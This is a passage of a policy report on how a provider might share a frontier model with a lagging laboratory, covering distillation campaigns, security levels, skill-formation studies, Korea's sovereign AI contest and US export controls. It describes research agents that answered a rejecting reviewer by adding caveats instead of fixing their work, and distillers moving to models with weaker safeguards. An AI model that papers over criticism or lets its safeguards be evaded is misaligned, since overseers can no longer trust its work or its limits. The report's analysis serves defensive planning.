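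Companies' stated plans have been more ambitious than these estimates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the elements common to twelve companies' policies. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared companies' plans and found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect weights from states, though the post expressed doubt that it would be ready in time. The post described SL3 as appropriate for the models of the day, because criminals might steal one and publish it. It said real assurance would need SL5, but argued that a careful company shouldn't take on that burden alone while less careful rivals pressed ahead.

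If the laboratory hosted a copy of the weights, that copy would be only as secure as the laboratory's own site. Thieves can target whichever site is easiest to break into, so a provider at SL3 should require at least SL3 from anyone who hosts its weights. The laboratory's own government may also be one of the states that SL3 can't keep out. For most laboratories, these are strong reasons to leave the weights with the provider.

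### Distillation campaigns

Imitating a model takes much less data than copying it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

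Each account made fewer than 700 exchanges on average, which would not look unusual for a single account. If an average answer had 2,000 tokens, all 16 million answers would take up about 128 gigabytes, an eighth of the size of the example model file. DeepSeek's share would be only 1.2 gigabytes. The forty researchers, receiving a million tokens a day each, would collect as many answers as DeepSeek in about eight days, and a cap strict enough to prevent that would also rule out most useful work.

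Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company through network addresses, request data and other technical traces, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic released a new model while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model. Such detail makes the accusation more credible, but Anthropic didn't publish records that would let outsiders repeat the count.

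On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, it named six Chinese companies, including all three in Anthropic's February post, and described campaigns against several American developers since at least late 2024. The agencies have their own sources, though they may also have used data from the developers. The advisory supports the general accusation but doesn't verify the figure of 16 million.

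They said only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

The American companies making these accusations compete with the Chinese firms they accuse. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned Congress about DeepSeek in February and separately accused Moonshot on 30 September. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse the American companies of training on others' work without permission. That weakens the companies' moral complaint, but it does not affect whether the campaigns took place.

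By September Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
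| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which only vetted organisations can use. This is some evidence that restricting access to known parties helps, although Anthropic can report only the attempts it noticed.

### What account checks and monitoring add

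A distiller's individual requests can look harmless, so the provider has to look for patterns across many of them. In February Anthropic described three signs of distillation: a huge volume of requests in a few areas, a repetitive structure, and content of the kind most valuable for training a model. It looks for these patterns with classifiers, programs trained to sort requests, and uses other tools to recognise accounts that act together. When it is confident, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts. It also summarises Claude's reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training.

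According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract the cyber abilities of Claude Fable 5 but gave up when safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A provider acting alone may only push a distiller towards a competitor, so companies have reason to share what they detect.

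Identity checks are less dependable when customers are strangers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells Chinese users access to American models, often at 70 to 90% below the official price. Some intermediaries supply false documents or recruit real people to pass the checks. The market serves students, professors and hobbyists as well as AI companies, and some sellers also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Uren expects government action to have limited effect because so many people profit from the market. He considers penalties on particular companies more promising but doubts that Washington will risk its trade relationship with China.

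A distiller who buys old conversations does not need to use the provider's service. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some of those conversations came from legitimate accounts, which makes the practice hard to stop by checking accounts.

Honest users lose privacy too. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges for training. Some of the requests contained company documents and working passwords. The laboratory should get access directly from the provider and forbid staff to use cheap resellers for anything confidential.

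Supervised access avoids much of this trouble because the provider knows which laboratory is using the model and can cap and log its use. The provider can also ask the laboratory to record the training data for every model it builds, and have an outside reviewer check samples of that data for answers from the provider's model. Staff could still hide a dataset, but many people would have to keep the secret, and the laboratory would risk losing both the model and the engineers' help.

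Honest research can look like distillation. To compare several versions of its own small model, the laboratory might send the provider's model 50,000 similar answers to grade. For a safety test, it might repeatedly ask the provider's model to explain its reasoning. Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters most often exploited those routes, so honest newcomers now face stricter checks too. The laboratory could tell the provider about large batches in advance and ask for a named contact who can quickly lift a mistaken block.

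It should also ask what the provider does when it is unsure whether a customer is distilling its model. In the September advisory, the American agencies suggested subtly altering answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objected that every mistake would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing. Fable's hidden limits were unpopular for the same reason. A provider that knows the recipient doesn't need to alter answers secretly, because it can telephone the laboratory.

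### How much a distilled model gains

Anthropic argues that distillation gives a large advantage. In its own research, distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. Anthropic also found that a distilled model, which doesn't inherit the teacher model's safeguards, could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. If that holds generally, a provider can't make distillation safe just by filtering out dangerous topics.

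The American agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI strategy. They also said that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data acquired this way. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a slightly weaker claim in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes him as saying that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

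None of these claims measures how much distillation contributed to a rival's model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. The number of exchanges doesn't show this either, because a developer can collect millions of answers and find most of them useless.

Training on a stronger model's answers can greatly improve a weaker model, but it may not be enough to surpass the best ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training an existing model of 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples of answers from R1, its own reasoning model. The trained model solved about 73% of the problems from a hard American school mathematics competition. The same model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it directly by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers. However,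 DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, which closed providers now try to hide. DeepSeek also wrote that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the imitations about as good as ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the models had learned its style and improved little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. Because the models were small and the data was simpler than what distillers use today, the experiment probably understates what a skilled company can achieve now.

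A student's abilities depend partly on how many answers its developer can obtain and how much computing power the developer has for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers. Anthropic likewise says that distilling at scale takes advanced chips. A company with a strong base model and plenty of chips can probably use distillation to close much of the gap in particular skills, but it would still need its own research to surpass the model it copied.

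The forty researchers would gain a better small model and some practice in preparing data and training on it, but they would learn little about pre-training. A cautious provider could let them distil an older model whose abilities are already available elsewhere, then have them test which safeguards the distilled model lost and rebuild those. The researchers would learn a technique common in industry while getting little that they couldn't have downloaded.

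### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Methods are harder to contain than weights or answers. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND pointed out that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and that many staff need to know it. Two years later, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They found 44 ways such a secret could leak. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough, so a cap on outgoing data does not help.

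Secrets can also leak through ordinary office systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their job requires. They propose five levels of protection, like those for weights. The first two mostly extend normal company practice, and the third adds formal classification and controls on insiders. At the highest two, a company might need isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years and require government help. Under the framework, each organisation decides which secrets need this protection.

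Strict compartments would badly damage a teaching programme. An engineer explaining why a training run failed may need to discuss the data, the software and the chips together, which could be in three different compartments. The provider could instead base lessons on an older model, whose methods rivals have partly matched, and let its engineers talk freely about it. The researchers would miss the newest techniques but still see how experienced people work out why something failed.

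A provider may never find out that a secret has leaked. A competitor that starts using the same unpublished method may have hired someone who knew it, heard a rumour or worked it out alone. The provider also can't make visitors forget what they learn, so before each visit it should decide what it could tolerate everyone knowing.

### Outsiders on a recipient's account

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to the named Glasswing partners and about forty other organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group reached the model through a supplier's environment, and an employee of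 one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have been involved.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the supplier. There are no reports that the group took the weights. Its members reportedly acted out of curiosity and didn't use the model for cyberattacks. But they still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so for two weeks the safeguards had evidently failed to shut them out.

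Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, a security officer at another company, who thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. He also took it as proof that China had breached the model, for which he offered no evidence. His first point is sound, and simple arithmetic supports it. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one such failure is

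1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person with access has a one in a thousand chance of causing a breach in a given year, the yearly risk of at least one breach is about 4% with forty people and about 86% with two thousand. The real chance is unknown, and one careless supplier can expose everyone at once, but a small group is still easier to protect.

Theft of a recipient's credentials can harm other people as well as the provider. Anthropic describes a case in which criminals stole AI access keys from a company's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Requests made with a stolen key appear in the logs under the rightful owner's name, so a laboratory whose key was stolen would have to explain them to the provider, and perhaps to the police.

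Replacing keys weekly, as Anthropic already requires in one programme, would have made that key useless after seven days. The provider can also restrict each key to the laboratory's own network and alert both sides when use jumps. These measures inconvenience honest staff, whose scripts break when a key expires and who face extra steps when they travel. The laboratory can also send each of its forty researchers a weekly list of their own sessions and ask them to report any they don't recognise, a check that is impractical for a partnership with thousands of users.

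## Turning access into expertise

The session logs a provider keeps for security record how often each of the forty researchers uses the model, but not whether anyone is becoming more skilled. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the stock-formation gap, because usage records capture the use of existing skills far better than the learning of new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Most of those groups have been programmers and students, so a developer who is behind has to extrapolate from their results to its own researchers.

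### Learning to use a model

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. The research came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The 52 participants, mostly freelance or professional developers, had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write complete answers. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and was told to finish as fast as possible. They then took a 27-point quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

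The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points, which would be 15% of the total.) The difference was statistically significant, and it was largest on the questions about finding errors. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to find errors. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, though everyone who had it finished the second task, while four of the 26 participants without it didn't.

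Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
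| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked for explanations did about as well as those who had no assistant, or better. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the stronger programmers may have been more inclined to ask. The quiz also came straight after an hour's work, so it doesn't show what a year of AI use would do. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with newer agents, which write code with few questions from the user.

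In an older experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had Codex, an early OpenAI code generator, wrote correct code 1.8 times as often during training as those who didn't. The two groups then did about equally well on tests without Codex, including one a week later. The Codex group also had to modify code by hand between the writing tasks, so they kept practising.

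Other research suggests that learning with AI depends on whether people still do the reasoning. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants worked alone, then with AI on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for AI did worse once it was gone, although people who were struggling may have asked more often. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and warns that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work with very different skills. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a trial in which students learned more, in less time, from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class. The tutor's designers had made sure students completed the reasoning steps themselves.

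The laboratory could ask its researchers to attempt a problem before consulting the model, and to explain to a colleague any code they accept from it. That would slow them down, so the director should decide which projects are for learning and let the staff work as fast as they like on the rest.

### Learning to test, adapt and build

Ordinary use teaches people to notice wrong answers. A tester also has to work out whether a failure comes from the model or from how the test was run, and a recent experiment on AI agents shows how hard that can be. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for chips to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original papers' authors graded the results.

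The team had to make several technical decisions before it could trust the test. An early trial with one OpenAI model failed because the model couldn't work with the software that ran the agent, so the team switched to Claude Opus 4.8. In trial runs, Opus wrote much worse papers with its reasoning turned off. During the main runs, a bug forced the software to restart its session 14 times in one case and five in the other. A less careful team might have blamed the model for all of this. The forty researchers would learn to recognise such problems much faster by working with someone who had already encountered them.

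The researchers would need to learn to choose training data to adapt a model. Kirgis and colleagues cite another project in which agents trained an existing model further and poorly chosen data was a main cause of failure. A hosted fine-tuning service leaves the choice of data to the customer, but this gives useful practice only if someone competent criticises the choice. No published study appears to measure how much people learn from such a service.

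Using a finished model is the kind of access that teaches developers least about building one, but the model can help with the engineering. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers with almost no human help. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

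The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. A reviewing program repeatedly rejected their drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

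These are only two research questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because of its limits on AI development, and stronger models may do better.

If the pattern holds for now, the forty researchers can leave much of the engineering to a model, and the scarce skill is judging which experiments are worth running and when to abandon them. A beginner who lets an agent run a whole project gets no practice in making these judgments, and may not notice that the resulting paper is bad.

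### What access programmes have measured

Public programmes that give researchers access to computing and models should provide better evidence than hour-long experiments. The largest American one is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads. Researchers can apply for computing time and, according to NSF's *NAIRR Tri Fold Brochure*, for API access to certain models. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* reports an early count of more than 150 awards.

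NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes what some recipients achieved. For example, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built a tool to test whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code. Such accounts show that good researchers used the resources, but not whether they became more skilled or would have managed the work without the programme. Published evaluations of either question are hard to find.

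There is even less evidence on developers behind the frontier. No study seems to have tested such a developer's staff before and after a period of supervised access, or compared them with similar staff who had only open-weight models. So nobody can say with confidence how much the forty researchers would learn from a year with a provider's model. AI models gave novices no clear advantage in the biology trial described earlier, which is a reason not to be too optimistic.

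### What South Korea is paying for

South Korea has spent heavily to have its own companies train AI models, although anyone can download strong ones. In June 2025 the government launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, a contest in which five teams received government-owned chips and judges eliminated teams in rounds. The goal was to build models that performed about 95% as well as the world's best. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* says the project was meant to end technological, cultural and economic dependence. Teams therefore had to design and train their own models and could not qualify by fine-tuning someone else's.

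On 1 January 2026 another company's chief executive claimed that one contestant, the start-up Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese open model. He cited a 96.8% similarity between certain weights in the two models. These weights only rescale signals between layers. They usually start at the same value and change little in training, so they can be similar even in unrelated models. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Upstage held a public session the next day and disclosed the model's entire training record, which settled the dispute. A team that has trained its own model has months of such records, which are hard to fake.

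On 15 January the science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, part of Korea's largest internet company, because its model used encoders with weights taken unchanged from an existing open model. Encoders are the components that turn video and sound into numbers the rest of the model can process. At a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that outside encoders were common and that the problem was that Naver had not trained them further. The ministry wanted teams to do their own training instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience". Naver replied that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed part was small, but the evaluation had already ended.

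This makes sense as a rule about learning, because a team learns much less from connecting a finished encoder than from training one. It is less convincing as a judgement of Naver's skill, since the company had been training large language models for years. Ryu promised to make the standard clearer by scoring teams on how much of the training they did themselves. The ministry also eliminated the team led by NC AI, although it had planned to cut only one of the five. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reports that neither company wanted to re-enter.

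A start-up called Motif Technologies took the vacant place. In August its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark, the best result from any country except the United States and China. The judges still eliminated Motif because it did less well on usability, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Each of the three remaining teams was to receive about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, and the ministry plans to choose two finalists in early 2027.

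By October the ministry had concluded that the contest wouldn't be enough. Ryu said the gap with the best models had widened since Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* reports that many in the industry called the elimination rounds a failure. The government kept the contest but proposed a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) frontier programme, with most of the money for chips. An academic quoted in The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) suggested upgrading existing models instead, and not paying twice for data and other resources.

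In a question-and-answer session published by iNews24 (2026), Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. He thought that with roughly 5 trillion won of public money and as much again from private investors, over $7 billion in total, Korea could aim for a model close to China's best open ones. Such a model would not be much better than those Korea could download.

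That would be a poor bargain for a government that only wanted to use a model. The spending is easier to defend as a way to keep people who can build the next one, in case foreign developers stop publishing weights or change their licences. It is harder to tell whether Korea is getting those people. The judges scored the models, with up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert reviews and 25 for user ratings, but didn't test the staff. One of LG AI Research's heads told iNews24 that his team had built up technical assets and know-how, but this is weak evidence because any contestant would be expected to say it. Upstage planned to recruit scholars from Stanford and New York University, who could improve its model without its existing staff learning much.

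The forty researchers could face the same rule. If their government also wants a model trained from scratch, their fine-tuned version of the provider's model might not count, so the director should get a written definition of what counts before the work starts.

### Teaching that goes beyond use

Collins' laser builders and Australia's submariners learned beside experienced people, and placements in the provider's offices are probably the most effective way to teach judgement in AI too. They also carry the greatest risk of exposing the provider's secret methods. The provider can reduce that risk by sending an engineer to the laboratory instead. The engineer can teach from the laboratory's own failing runs and choose what to reveal, but the researchers will see less of how a frontier company works. The laboratory also risks losing its best trainees, since the provider may offer them jobs.

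In a joint evaluation, the two sides can design their tests of the same model separately, write down what they expect to find, and compare their findings afterwards. Written predictions matter because people easily convince themselves later that they knew the answer. Kirgis and colleagues collected theirs before sharing any results, so they could show that most of their collaborators had underrated the agents' engineering. Tests of everyday abilities, such as answering questions in the laboratory's own language, reveal little sensitive information. The provider may want to limit tests of dangerous abilities to a few cleared staff, because those tests pass on sensitive methods.

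When fine-tuning is supervised, an engineer from the provider reviews the researchers' data and measure of success before training and goes through the result with them afterwards, which an ordinary fine-tuning service doesn't include. Most of the engineer's advice is widely known, but explaining why certain data had a bad effect on the model may reveal parts of the provider's own post-training recipe, which is valuable to a competitor. Using an open-weight model and published settings avoids most of this problem.

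Practice training runs on small open models reveal the least unpublished knowledge. An instructor can hide faults in them, such as a corrupted batch of data or a learning rate set too high, and time how long the researchers take to find them. The main danger is that a visiting engineer suggests an unpublished setting out of habit. Small runs also don't expose researchers to some of the problems that arise when training on thousands of chips.

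The researchers could learn about that trouble from shared incident reviews. Once a month, each side would present something that went wrong and explain the first sign of it, who decided what to do, and what would have caught it earlier. These reviews teach safe handling better than they teach building. They can expose the provider's security weaknesses and details of its infrastructure, so the provider should present a fault only after fixing it, and leave out names, customers and system diagrams. The laboratory should present even its embarrassing mistakes, or it will get advice on the wrong problems.

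### An invented twelve-month programme

The following programme, including its costs and results, is invented. It is designed to test whether its forty researchers learn more from a year with a provider's model and engineers than from a year with open-weight models, which can't be determined from existing evidence.

The laboratory tests all forty researchers, pairs those with similar scores, and tosses a coin to decide which of each pair joins the access group. The other twenty form the comparison group and may use only open-weight models, even for help with their code. They receive as many hours of teaching as the access group, from instructors the laboratory hires. Each researcher spends 640 hours on the programme and the rest of the year on other work.

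| Months | Hours per person | Access group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | First skill tests, security training | The same |
| 2–3 | 100 | Use the provider's model on laboratory projects | Use open-weight models on similar projects |
| 4–5 | 120 | Joint evaluation with the provider | Evaluate an open-weight model with hired testers |
| 6–7 | 120 | Fine-tune the provider's model under supervision | Fine-tune an open-weight model under supervision |
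| 8–11 | 220 | Train small models from scratch, with the provider's engineers advising and joining incident reviews | Train the same models, with hired instructors advising and reviews of published failures |
| 12 | 40 | Final skill tests | The same |

For the training stage, each group divides into four teams of five. Every team trains a model with 1 billion weights five times, with different hidden faults. Each group then trains one model with 7 billion weights on 140 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

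6 × 7 billion × 140 billion ≈ 5.9 × 10²¹ operations

In practice, an Nvidia H100 chip performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run needs about 4,100 chip-hours, or less than three days on 64 chips. A small run on 20 billion tokens needs about 83 chip-hours. The forty small runs and two large ones need about 11,500 chip-hours in total. The budget is 25,000 chip-hours, to leave room for restarts, fine-tuning and inspecting models.

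| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 hours at $3 | $75,000 |
| Model use | $5,000 per researcher | $200,000 |
| Teaching | 1,500 hours per group at $250 | $750,000 |
| Researchers' time | 25,600 hours at $60 | $1,536,000 |
| Total | | $2,561,000 |

Almost nine-tenths of the budget goes to people's time, excluding any fee for access. The allowance for model use would pay for fewer than two of the agent runs that Kirgis and colleagues set up, so the researchers will have to choose which questions to use an agent for.

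The skill tests have four parts, each worth 25 points. In the first part, on using models, researchers complete a task with an open-weight model and have to catch errors that the examiners planted in its answers. In the second, on testing, they look for hidden bad behaviour in a small model. In the third, on adapting, they improve a model at one task without harming its other skills. In the fourth, on building, they read the log of a failing run, name the cause and choose where to restart. They may use AI help only in the first part. Half of each group takes version A at the start and version B at the end, and the other half does the reverse. Outside examiners mark the answers without knowing which group each researcher is in.

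Everyone takes the tests in a supervised room with screen recording. In early trials for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning.

Twenty people per group isn't many. Suppose scores typically vary by 15 points between researchers, and that first and final scores have a correlation of 0.7. The smallest difference that the laboratory would have a good chance (80%) of detecting is then about

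2.8 × 15 × √(2/20) × √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 9.5 points

The real figure is somewhat higher, because members of a team learn from one another and their scores are not fully independent.

Suppose both groups average 42 at the start, and after a year the access group averages 68 and the comparison group 61. Some of the improvement in both groups may come from having taken a similar test before. The gap is 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 14. If the director and the ministry had agreed beforehand to renew full access only for a 10-point advantage, this result wouldn't meet that standard, but it wouldn't rule out an advantage that large. They could reasonably renew on a smaller scale, perhaps for the five people who test the model with relaxed safeguards, and put most of the teaching budget into practice runs.

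The comparison has other weaknesses. The access group had a different model and different teachers, so the laboratory can't tell which caused the difference in results. If the provider let its engineers teach both groups, the test would isolate the effect of the model. The groups also share a canteen and will pass useful advice to each other, which makes the access group's advantage look smaller than it is. A final round of tests six months later would show how much skill each group had retained, provided the laboratory had given them work that used it.

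## Working under government permission and ending access

The twelve-month programme depends on the provider's model staying available all year. Even if the provider promises not to cut the researchers off, its government can order it to end access, as the American government ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026. The laboratory's director needs an agreement that covers both such an order and the ordinary ways that access ends.

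### Controlling a model that stays on its server

The company that owns a hosted model decides which accounts can use it, and must obey the law of the country where it operates. A government can therefore shut out users all over the world with one order to the company, without having to stop a file at the border.

The American government has used export law for this. The Export Administration Regulations cover "technology" as well as goods, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. According to Just Security, the Commerce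 Department had often used such letters to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

The first American attempt to control exports of AI models dealt only with weights. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations on the export control list but exempted open-weight models. That threshold is about 17,000 times the number of operations in the laboratory's planned run with 7 billion weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and wouldn't enforce it. BIS didn't formally remove the control on weights until November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

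That rule could have stopped a laboratory from getting its own copy of a closed model, but it would not have affected a laboratory that used the model through an API. The June 2026 order did affect laboratories that used the model that way.

### From the June directive to the chip rule

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary review of advanced models. Companies would submit a model to the government up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners" (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

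At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

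Anthropic had extended its Mythos programme to Indian companies only days before the shutdown, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. The shutdown reportedly also ended the National Security Agency's access to Mythos.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that there were about 100 of them. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos among its other partners, at home and abroad. The company also promised the government earlier access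 to powerful new models, along with staff and computing capacity for testing them.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 under similar limits that June, but without a legal order. At the government's request, it first gave access only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks and said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

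In July the White House opened Gold Eagle, officially a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate fixes for software flaws. Three days later CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating who could use the newest models (reposted in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One of CNBC's sources said Gold Eagle would have the authority to choose the partners for new models (Quartz, 2026).

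A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release a model, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Both accounts could be partly true. A company may be legally free to refuse a request but comply anyway, especially when the government has just shut down a competitor's product.

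In August the White House discussed its finished review framework with leading companies and decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that this left the public and much of the industry unsure which models it covered and who the trusted partners were. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described memberships that companies badly wanted but didn't know how to get. At least one part of the government's role is public. Under Anthropic's October rules, the company and the government jointly review new applicants to the company's highest cybersecurity tier.

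Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides companies based in China and certain other countries with more than roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The government wanted to stop companies from getting round export limits by renting American chips in third countries, as it explained in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

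The rule also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Singapore's DSO, which trains its own language models, wouldn't qualify for that exception.

As of December 2026, the control list no longer has an entry for model weights. But BIS can still send a provider another letter like the one in June, so a foreign laboratory can't protect itself by checking the published rules.

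### The government's reasons and the objections

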